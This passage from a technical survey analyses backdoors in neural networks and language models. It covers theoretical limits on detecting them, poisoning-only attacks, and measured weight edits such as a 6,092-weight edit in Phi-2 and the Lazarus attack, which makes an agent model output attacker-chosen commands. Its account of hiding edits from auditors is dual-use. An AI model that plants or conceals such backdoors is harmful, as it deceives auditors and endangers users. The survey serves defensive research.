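If the samples are pure noise, the network is exactly a clean reference model, and otherwise it is exactly a backdoored one. The detector's output therefore solves the sparse PCA detection problem with the same accuracy. A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags, which equals 1 minus the sum of its error rates. If sparse PCA detection is hard and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t), every polynomial-time detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider.

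The experiments covered three network designs and three image collections. CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects, SVHN contains house numbers and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
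| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their own measurements range from 0.2 to 9.1.

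They also ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten clean models in each of the table's nine settings. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. These figures ignore the sign of the difference in flag rates, so with only ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. Across all nine settings, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 clean ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, which may be a weak signal. All three methods look for triggers by running the model, so their failure doesn't test the theorem's much broader claim.

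### Is the noised model the right comparison?

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a noised model defined by the attacker's procedure. Eggen and colleagues object that this noised model is not the original model and that its weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. In their constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model with the output of the honest training algorithm.

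Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on what it computes. If the noise leaves every prediction unchanged, a sound detector that passes the original model must also pass the noised one, so it cannot catch the backdoored model either. Their measurements mostly support the premise that predictions stay the same. The noise changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points, and the noised and original models agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images.

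The reply is convincing for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a customer who ordered an ordinary fine-tuned classifier can refuse any model whose weights do not look like the result of honest training. Unexplained noise in a few neurons of the last layer might be enough reason to refuse. This rule would also reject harmless noised models, but honest suppliers have no reason to make them. The theorem does not rule out such a test, and the published detector results do not address it because they compare backdoored models only with noised ones.

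### Accuracy as a test

Choudhary and colleagues allow the auditor to know the original model and the kind of data it classifies, so the auditor can measure accuracy. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the reference models averaged 94.3% accuracy (standard deviation 0.3 points) and the backdoored models averaged 85.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points). If both sets of accuracies are roughly normally distributed, flagging every model below 93.4% would falsely flag about 0.1% of the reference models and catch about 94% of the backdoored ones. None of the three published detectors did nearly as well on these models. The same test would be weak for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

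A customer may not know what accuracy to expect, and a dishonest supplier could quote the lower figure from the start. But the theorem covers every fast test, including this one. If the test succeeds this often, the tested models must be outside the range where the theorem's guarantee applies.

The strength of the edits explains why. Choudhary and colleagues report that θ was between 337 and 660 times k in the vision transformer. With 384 inputs and ten edited neurons, √(log d / t) is 0.77, so the theorem requires θ to be well below 0.77k. The actual values were more than 400 times that limit. The researchers argue that θ is compatible with the theorem because θ/k did not increase with the width of the layer. This addresses how θ might grow in much wider layers, but not whether it was small enough in the networks they tested.

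At this strength, an auditor who knew the original weights could detect the backdoor without finding the secret direction. The auditor would subtract the original weights from those of the ten edited neurons, divide by τ and add up the squares. Noise alone gives a sum of about 3,840, with a standard deviation of 88, and the backdoor adds 64,000 or more on average.

Even with smaller edits, a result about the limit would guarantee little for a layer a few hundred inputs wide. For example, an advantage of 1/log d tends to zero as the width d grows, but it is still 0.17 at a width of 384 and 0.12 at 4,096. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give an explicit rate, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't supply one.

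The hardness assumption has two further weaknesses. It concerns a random sparse direction, but in all the experiments the direction came from optimising the trigger. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the optimisation is unpredictable enough, which is plausible but unproved. They also assume hardness for k as large as √d, the value they chose for their experiments. That is too strong, because the largest singular value detects edits from about √(d/t) upwards, which at k = √d is lower than k√(log d / t) by a factor of √(log d). For the vision transformer, √(d/t) and k√(log d / t) are 6.2 and 15 respectively.

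### A conjecture about trained networks

Eggen and colleagues do without a proof so that they can avoid an artificial null. They strengthen a direction that the network already uses and conjecture that no practical test would detect the edit. For some settings, the conjecture covers even an auditor who knows the edit's direction and strength.

This is a different kind of claim from the sparse PCA results. Once the auditor knows the direction, there is nothing left to search for, so the difficulty must come from not knowing what clean weights look like or from natural variation large enough to hide the edit. The conjecture would not apply to an auditor with a trusted base model and a set of clean fine-tunes.

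The experiments support the conjecture only indirectly. The backdoored models misclassified between 85% and 100% of triggered images as intended, but part of this effect came from the trigger alone, since the same images often fooled the clean model too. Editing the weights raised the success rate from 19% to 96% for one pair of blood-cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue types. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to 9 percentage points in ResNet-18 and up to 3 in the vision transformer, which again could reveal that some of the models were edited. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for how strong the edit can be before it becomes detectable.

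### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a central assumption of complexity theory, states that 3-SAT, a problem about satisfying many simple logical conditions, takes exponential time in the worst case. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that an AI model from OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 and that the company verified the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

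The backdoor constructions did not depend on ETH. Planted clique concerns random graphs rather than the hardest cases of 3-SAT, and researchers never derived its hardness from ETH. No one believed that it takes exponential time either, because checking every group of slightly more than 2 log₂ n points takes about n^(2 log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The hardness of sparse PCA follows from that of planted clique, so it did not depend on ETH either.

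LWE and CLWE are based on approximate lattice problems, whose hardness researchers have not derived from ETH. Some other lattice results did assume a stronger form of ETH, which was refuted along with it. *On Beating 2^n for the Closest Vector Problem* describes one, a lower bound of nearly 2ⁿ steps for finding the exact nearest lattice point under certain unusual measures of distance. That bound is now unsupported, but the security of LWE did not depend on it.

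The new algorithm also does not help an auditor in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

Separately, Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems in 2026. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that no repair to the analysis can make the algorithm work. The assumption behind the Fourier construction therefore still stands.

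Planted clique also remains open, and cryptographers still build on it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), which appeared in November, uses a version of the conjecture that rules out even some algorithms slower than polynomial time. But ETH had also withstood nearly 30 years of attempts to refute it, so a long record of failed attempts is weaker evidence than it seemed. A fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the main support for both the ReLU construction and the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues, but it would not automatically give auditors a test, because the known reduction turns sparse PCA tests into clique detectors and not the other way round.

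## Can a backdoor leave no statistical trace, and who could plant one?

The backdoors built on sparse PCA and lattice problems stay hidden only while nobody has a fast algorithm for those problems. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that one family of deep networks allows a backdoor without this weakness. The weights of honest and backdoored models follow almost the same distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which. But the attacker has to control the network before training starts, which many attackers can't do.

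### A backdoor in a frozen random layer

The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix with far fewer outputs (m) than inputs (n). Its entries are independent draws from N(0,1), and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
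- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Engineers use frozen random layers because these layers compress data while roughly preserving distances. Ordinary language models don't meet the first constraint, however, because training adjusts their first layer. The second constraint is more restrictive. Ordinary ReLU units violate it by turning every negative value into zero, so the network needs leaky ReLU units, which only shrink negative values. The later layers also cannot compress their input, which rules out the usual image classifier with ten outputs.

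The attacker knows a secret pattern z, a list of n values that are each +1 or −1. Adding z to an input x changes every coordinate, but the first layer A gives nearly the same output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero. The later layers can't amplify this tiny difference much, so the final outputs nearly agree. The trigger keeps the output the same when it ought to change. In an image-matching system, for example, the attacker could pass off an altered picture as a match for the original. Unlike the dishonest supplier of the loan classifier, the attacker cannot choose the output.

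To measure what the secret is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues ask how close together an efficient algorithm without z could bring the outputs of any two different inputs. The backdoor's strength is that distance divided by the distance the attacker achieves with z. Their theorem gives two bounds:

- the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor
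- the strength is at least of order 2^(n/m) / (D√(nm)), again up to small factors

D is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio of the most to the least they can stretch a distance. The first bound needs no unproven assumption, but the second requires lattice problems to be hard, since otherwise outsiders might find equally good pairs. By the same measure, the Fourier-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has a strength below 1, because people without the key can efficiently find better adversarial inputs than the key provides.

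### Why the weights show almost no trace

An honest random layer already contains many patterns like z. For any given pattern, each of the m entries of Az follows N(0, n), so it lies within κ√n of zero with probability about 0.8κ when κ is small. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, and the expected number that bring all m entries this close to zero is

E₀[N] ≈ 2ⁿ (0.8κ)^m.

This number is large as long as κ is somewhat above 2^(−n/m). Such patterns exist in every honest layer, but no known efficient algorithm finds them. The attacker gets one by choosing the pattern first and then drawing the layer only from the Gaussian matrices for which it works.

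A matrix with twice as many working patterns is twice as likely to come out of this procedure. The likelihood ratio between backdoored and honest layers is therefore

L = N(A) / E₀[N],

where N(A) is the number of working patterns in the matrix A. If every matrix had the same number, L would always be 1 and the two distributions would be identical. In fact the number varies a little. Bogdanov and colleagues bound its second moment, much as Ingster did for scattered edits. When the patterns are numerous, E₀[L²] is roughly 1/√(1 − m/n), and the inequality TV ≤ ½√(E₀[L²] − 1) then puts the total variation distance at no more than about 0.35√(m/n) for small m/n.

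The small remaining trace is easy to measure. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component along z, so it lacks one of the n independent components of an honest row. This lowers the sum of all the squared weights, the chi-square statistic again, by about m on average. The sum's standard deviation in an honest layer is √(2mn), so the backdoor shifts it by √(m/2n) standard deviations. Bogdanov and colleagues use this norm test to show that their upper bound is nearly as low as it can be.

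| First layer (outputs × inputs) | Sum of error rates, norm test | Approximate minimum for any test | 2^(n/m) / √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 784 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 49 × 784 | 0.93 | 0.91 | about 330 |
| 64 × 4096 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column gives the guaranteed strength before dividing by D, ignoring constants. The guarantee is empty when the strength is below 1. D can be large because leaky ReLU units usually multiply negative values by 0.01, so each layer of them can multiply D by 100. Four such layers could raise D by a factor of 10⁸, which would leave no guarantee for the 49 × 784 layer but a guaranteed strength of about 10⁸ for the 64 × 4096 layer.

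"No trace" therefore holds only in the limit. The norm test's advantage falls to 1% only when the layer has about 800 times as many inputs as outputs. Evidence can also add up across models. An auditor who pooled the sums of squares from 67 backdoored models from one supplier, each with a 256 × 784 first layer, would reach 5% false alarms and 5% misses.

### The demonstration and its limits

Bogdanov and colleagues built a network of this kind for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that should be similar for similar garments. A simple classifier that used these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. When they added a scaled-up version of the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot, the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's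 than another boot's embedding was.

The first layer had 256 outputs and 784 inputs, the shape in the first row of the table. Bogdanov and colleagues do not determine the exact total variation distance for their settings, but the norm test shows it is at least about 0.16. The strength guarantee is vacuous at this size, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor works but does not test the theorem.

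In separate experiments, three algorithms searched for competing patterns in backdoored matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pattern gave outputs of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best algorithm reached 0.03 to 0.13. This suggests a strength of roughly 10⁹, but 2^(n/m) is only 1,024 for 10 outputs and about 10 for 30. An untampered matrix of the same size would almost certainly contain no pattern as good as the planted one, so an exhaustive search of all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns would expose the tampering.

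Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that such strong backdoors are no longer statistically undetectable but suggest they may still be computationally undetectable. But if the attacker makes Az extremely small, a lattice algorithm called LLL can recover the pattern in polynomial time, at least in theory. The rows of one backdoored matrix passed a standard test for a bell-curve shape, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because it barely changes the distribution of individual entries.

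### Who could plant it

Unlike someone making a small edit to a finished model, the attacker here supplies the entire first layer before training begins, and the rest of the network trains on top of it. No honest version of that layer exists, so the auditor has no weight difference to examine. If an attacker instead swapped the frozen layer of an existing model, someone with the original could detect the change by comparing the two layers exactly, since a frozen layer has no training noise.

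The first constraint also suggests a defence, in which the customer would generate the random layer and require the supplier to use it. Because training never changes the layer, the customer could confirm that the supplier complied with one exact comparison at delivery. The supplier would then face the same search problem as everyone else.

### Backdoors hidden by obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a supplier who can train the network in any way but obfuscates it before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it computes almost exactly the same outputs but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The paper's backdoor method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of rewriting that makes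 any two programs of equal size look alike if they give the same output on every input.

The dishonest supplier inserts a check before obfuscating the program. The check uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret seed into a longer string of random-looking bits, say from 128 bits to 256. It tests whether the generator, given part of the input as its seed, produces a number stored in the program. If the stored number were truly random, the chance that any seed produced it would be at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the check would almost certainly never succeed. A program with a check that never succeeds behaves exactly like one without it, and obfuscation makes the two look alike. The supplier instead stores a number that a secret seed does produce, which no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. An efficient auditor therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored network from an honest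 one, even with access to every weight. Adding a digital signature to the check also stops people who have seen triggered inputs from making new ones.

The proof again compares the backdoored network with unusual honest models. It converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. It assumes that honest suppliers do the same, so a customer who refuses obfuscated networks avoids the attack. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient to use in practice.

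In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues try to hide the backdoor's trigger. As Kaneko explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they write cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They aim to prevent an auditor who sees all the weights from finding an input that activates the backdoor. However, the added operations could still stand out in the weights.

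### An attacker who works only through training data

Many attackers, such as a dishonest data supplier or an outsider who edits public web pages, can only add examples to the training data. They control neither the first layer nor the final weights. A backdoor's trigger rule decides which inputs set it off, and may be as simple as the presence of a phrase or as elaborate as a writing style. Kaneko argued in October 2026 that an attacker who can only add training data cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

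Kaneko defines poisoning narrowly. The backdoor's trigger rule may influence training only through the labels, which mark each example as a trigger or not and so determine the response the model learns. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will later operate on. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule. The attacker may choose the distribution and even run the training.

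Suppose under these conditions, training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a backdoor that fires on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure. The resulting model is a classifier for the trigger rule, because the defender can feed it any input and see whether the backdoor fires. If this run goes as well as the attacker's, the classifier is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. If 1% of inputs are triggers, its error is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2%.

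Installing the rule by poisoning is therefore a way of learning it, so poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples. If poisoning can install a rule, the defender can reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender who sees everything the model receives can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels. Kaneko assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, apart from the rule.

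The argument does not cover the other attacks in this section, in which the attacker chooses the random numbers, the weights or the whole function. It also does not cover poisoned examples in which the attacker has tailored the inputs, and not just the labels, to a secret key.

Kaneko tested the argument on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the products and divide by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. A second copy of each model served as the defender and learned to answer yes or no from the same number of labelled examples.

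| Triggers in training data | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The ranges cover the four models. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing gives 0.50. Both the attacker and the defender succeed on the easy rule and fail on the hard one. The attacker's model fit the training examples for the hard rule with 0.82–0.87 accuracy but did not generalize to new lists. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is not as hard as real cryptography. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn the rule from this much data, whereas the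 proof covers every polynomial-time training procedure.

Three published attacks gave similar results when Kaneko adapted them to the same models. Average accuracy was 0.86 for the attacker and 0.84 for the defender when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words. In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every one of several secret strings. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5% error. When the defender had to obtain labels by running an existing trigger-recovery method on the model, it needed no extra examples for rules with up to two strings. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples.

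This result is of limited use to an auditor because it requires labelled triggers. Someone who already has thousands of inputs marked as triggers knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. An auditor who has the weights but no examples gains nothing directly from the theorem.

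### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input sets it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers yes or no.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
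3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can also draw random inputs along with the function's answers to them. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose any trigger could make the honest and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

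The result depends on the VC dimension of the functions the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Without limits on computation, the highest probability with which a defender can win is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence becomes reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

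As an example, assume the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender draws 100,000 random inputs, along with the suspect function's answers to them, and uses these to predict the function's answer on the given input. A classical learning algorithm makes this prediction with an average error of at most 1,000/100,000, or 1%. The chance that the sample contains an answer the backdoor has changed is at most 10%. The defender repeats the prediction many times with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With these numbers, the proof gives at most about 2% false alarms and 3% misses.

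If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000 instead, VC × ε is 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker could use 1,000 equally likely inputs on which every combination of answers is possible, and change only the answer at the trigger. The other 999 answers would contain no information about the changed one.

For a network with a billion weights, the VC dimension is probably a billion or more. The defence would then work only against backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion, and it would need billions of samples. A backdoor triggered by a rare four-token phrase could easily be that narrow, but the attacker usually picks the phrase, and the theorem requires an attack method that works for a random trigger.

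Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computation can protect any efficiently learnable class of functions, and some other classes too. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and a suitable pseudorandom function exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Kaneko's result does not contradict this, because an attacker who only poisons labels cannot choose the function directly.

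The lecture *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) describes ways to correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Suppose the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree 10 over a finite number system, and the model is wrong on at most 1 in 33 inputs. The user draws a random line through the input in question, asks the model about 11 other points on the line and uses the answers to calculate the value at the original input. Each point is random by itself, so the chance that any of the 11 answers is wrong is at most one third. Repeating this with new lines and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user must know the structure of the correct answers, and nobody knows this for a language model.

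### A detector that knows nothing about the attacker

Kaneko's theorem helps a defender who has seen the attack. An auditor who hasn't may want a detector that works against every poisoning strategy. Pichler and colleagues proved that when training samples can take infinitely many values, every detector has some attack that reduces it to guessing. This holds even if the auditor has the complete training set as well as the trained weights, so a detector that sees only the weights can't do better.

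When samples can take only |X| values, an average error rate of α requires a training set of at least

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)))

samples. The number β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, since their total variation distance must be at least 1 − β.

Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, so that poisoned samples look almost nothing like clean ones. The Iris data set, a small table of flower measurements, allows about 2.2 million different rows. The formula gives

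N ≥ −0.8 + √(0.65 + 2,238 × 1.609) ≈ 59.

A training set of ordinary size meets this condition. For a table of heart-disease patients with about 3 × 10¹³ possible rows, the minimum is roughly 230,000, far more than the few hundred patients in the usual version. For MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, it is about 10⁹⁴².

The square root comes from the same effect as in the birthday problem. If clean samples are spread evenly over all possible values, an attacker can draw poisoned samples from a small random subset of those values. An auditor who doesn't know the subset sees nothing unusual until values begin to repeat, which happens after about as many samples as the square root of the subset's size.

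Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough values. With 100 possible values, 10% of samples poisoned and the same α and β, a training set of about 3.8 million samples is enough, though fewer may also be enough.

A small example shows how an attacker who knows the test can evade it. The data are 150 points in a plane, each with one of two labels. The detector projects the points onto a fixed line and checks whether the projected values have the expected distribution. The attacker moves half of the points and swaps their labels in a way that leaves this distribution unchanged. The learned boundary between the labels shifts, but the test returns a p-value of 0.24 and does not flag the data.

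These are worst-case results. Natural images are not spread evenly over all possible pixel values, and most attackers do not tailor their data to one test. But a detector that relies on an assumption about the attack is reliable only when that assumption holds. Khilar's method, for example, assumes that the trigger token leaves a strong mark in the weight difference.

The following table compares the theoretical results by what each side controls.

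| Result | Attacker's access | Auditor's access | Kind of limit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered edits below the detection boundary | Some weights of a finished model | Reference model and exact noise distribution | Statistical | Independent Gaussian noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Frozen random first layer | All weights | Statistical, up to an advantage of order √(m/n) | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for its strength |
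| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Random numbers used in training | All weights and training data | Computational | Hard lattice problems |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Some neurons in the final layers | All weights | Computational | Planted clique; clean models contain added noise |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Whole network before obfuscation | All weights | Computational | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions; honest suppliers also obfuscate |
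| Draguns and colleagues | All weights | All weights | Computational, for finding a trigger | Secure cryptographic operations in the weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, unlimited computation | Whole function, but not the trigger | The function, random samples and one input | Statistical, unless ε is well below 1/VC | Random trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues, limited computation | Whole function, but not the trigger | The function, random samples and one input | Computational, for polynomial-size circuits | Indistinguishability obfuscation and pseudorandom functions |
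| Pichler and colleagues | Training data | Training set and exact clean distribution | Statistical, in the worst case | Auditor knows nothing about the attack |
| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | All weights and labelled triggers | No extra barrier to reconstructing the rule | As many labelled examples as the attacker used |

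## How small are real weight backdoors, and where do they fall against the limits?

To place a real backdoor relative to the detection boundary, an auditor needs to know how many weights changed, by how much, and how much those weights vary without tampering (the noise). Papers on attacks usually report the number of changed weights, but few report the sizes of the changes, and it is hard to find one that measures the noise. The placements below therefore use the noise scales from the earlier example, 0.0005 for an auditor who has clean fine-tunes and 0.02 for one who has only the suspect model.

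### 6,092 changed weights in Phi-2

The best-documented small edit comes from Neural Sentinel, Tanveer's project on planting and finding weight backdoors. Tanveer edited Phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2,779,683,840 weights, so that a trigger makes it output a short marker word. The edit changed 6,092 weights, about 0.0002% of the total.

Ordinary behaviour hardly changed. On eight fixed prompts, the two models always had the same most likely next token, and the average divergence between their output distributions was 0.000015. The two clean GPT-2 fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed diverged nearly 4,000 times as much, but this comparison is rough because GPT-2 is a different model.

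There is limited evidence that the backdoor works. Tanveer recorded that the complete marker appeared in a test output but not how often it appears, so there is no attack success rate. An attempt to make Phi-2 produce a longer tool request failed. Phi-2 was also the most favourable case. Of six edited models that Tanveer compared with their originals, only three still produced the target. In one of those three, Phi-4-mini, perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) rose from 33 to 10,894 on the same eight prompts.

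If the 6,092 edits were equal in size and scattered at unrelated positions, their place on the boundary would be:

- β = 1 − log 6,092 / log 2,779,683,840 = 1 − 8.715/21.746 = 0.599
- r = β − 1/2 = 0.099
- μ = √(2 × 0.099 × 21.746) ≈ 2.1

In theory, the edits stay hidden only if each is smaller than about 2.1 noise standard deviations. At this model's actual size, edits below about 1.2 standard deviations would be almost impossible to detect. The higher criticism test would detect edits above about 3.2 standard deviations at least 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

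Tanveer also gives the sizes of the changes. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.346, so the root-mean-square change is 0.346/√6,092 = 0.0044. The largest change is 0.0937, more than four times the standard deviation of typical trained weights.

| What the auditor has | Assumed noise scale | Root-mean-square edit, in noise standard deviations | Largest edit, in noise standard deviations |
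|---|---|---|---|
| Exact original | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Base model and clean fine-tunes | 0.0005 | 8.9 | 187 |
| Suspect model alone | 0.02 | 0.22 | 4.7 |

When clean fine-tunes are available for comparison, the edit is far above the detection limit. The largest-entry test detects a single edit of unknown sign 95% of the time once the edit reaches about 8.4 noise standard deviations. The largest change in Phi-2 would fall below that threshold only if the noise standard deviation exceeded 0.011, which is more than half the spread of the weights. Clean fine-tunes are very unlikely to vary that much.

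The edits are also concentrated in a few rows. Tanveer found outlying changes in three rows in total, across the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output matrix, which turns the final list into a score for each token. Each row has 2,560 entries, so three rows could hold all 6,092 changes. In these two matrices, comparing the rows' sums of squares catches a changed row 95% of the time if its change has a norm of about 22 noise standard deviations. If the whole edit lies in three rows, the change to at least one of them has a norm of at least 0.346/√3 = 0.20, which is 400 noise standard deviations for an auditor with clean fine-tunes.

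An auditor who has only the suspect model is much worse off. Even if the entire change were in one row, the change's norm would be only 17 noise standard deviations, below the 22 that the row test requires.

### A score of 226 from one changed row

Tanveer's own row check gave Phi-2 a score of 226.27, which looks like proof of an enormous edit. The check measures how far each row of a matrix moved from the exact original, subtracts the average over all rows and divides by the standard deviation over all rows. Suppose that only one row out of N changed, and that it moved by a distance d. The average is d/N and the standard deviation is d√(N−1)/N, so the score is

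(d − d/N) / (d√(N−1)/N) = √(N−1).

The distance cancels out of the score. Phi-2's embedding and output matrices have 51,200 rows each, and √51,199 is 226.27, the score Tanveer found. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount would have produced the same score, so the evidence that the Phi-2 edit is large is the change of 0.0937 rather than the score.

If k rows change by the same distance, the score is √((N−k)/k), so editing fewer rows raises it. Any edit confined to fewer than a tenth of a matrix's rows must give at least one row a score above 3, Tanveer's cut-off for an outlier. If the auditor has the exact original, an attacker therefore gains nothing on this check by editing fewer rows. Once honest fine-tuning has moved every row, the score does depend on the edit's size compared with ordinary changes.

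This may partly explain why Tanveer's attempts to evade the weight checks failed. Nine completed runs restricted the edits, and none produced the target phrase. Three of these runs kept the row score below 3, and one of those three models had also failed without the restriction. Each was a single run, so a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

A second check looked for weight differences concentrated in a few directions. It flagged one of the two changed matrices in Phi-2. One flagged matrix is enough to reject the model, so this result is not a 50% detection rate.

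### The Neural Sentinel scanner

Tanveer also built a scanner that labels models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. In a trial on 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored. It labeled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, as suspicious.

The scanner's accuracy depends on how the auditor treats a "suspicious" verdict. Rejecting every suspicious model would catch all five backdoors but raise a false alarm on every clean model. Rejecting only the models labelled backdoored would miss one of the five and raise no false alarms, although with only 17 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 16%. The test is also easier than it looks, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on these same models and several of the backdoored ones are related versions of one edited Llama model.

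The scanner's record provides little evidence about how visible small edits are. In this trial it worked without the original weights, and it gives its strongest verdict only if the model, when run, outputs something that resembles a harmful action. A backdoor that outputs a harmless marker would not receive that verdict, and the scanner rated Tanveer's edited GPT-2 model, which had such a target, only suspicious. The positives Tanveer lists are versions of Phi-4-mini and Llama, not the edited Phi-2.

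### Lazarus: six or seven whole neurons

Other attackers change whole neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, an attack that alters neurons that have almost no effect on a model's ordinary predictions. When the trigger appears, the model outputs a command chosen by the attacker. If the model is an agent controlling a computer, the computer may run that command.

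| Model | Neurons changed | Training examples | Attack success rate | Divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.018 |
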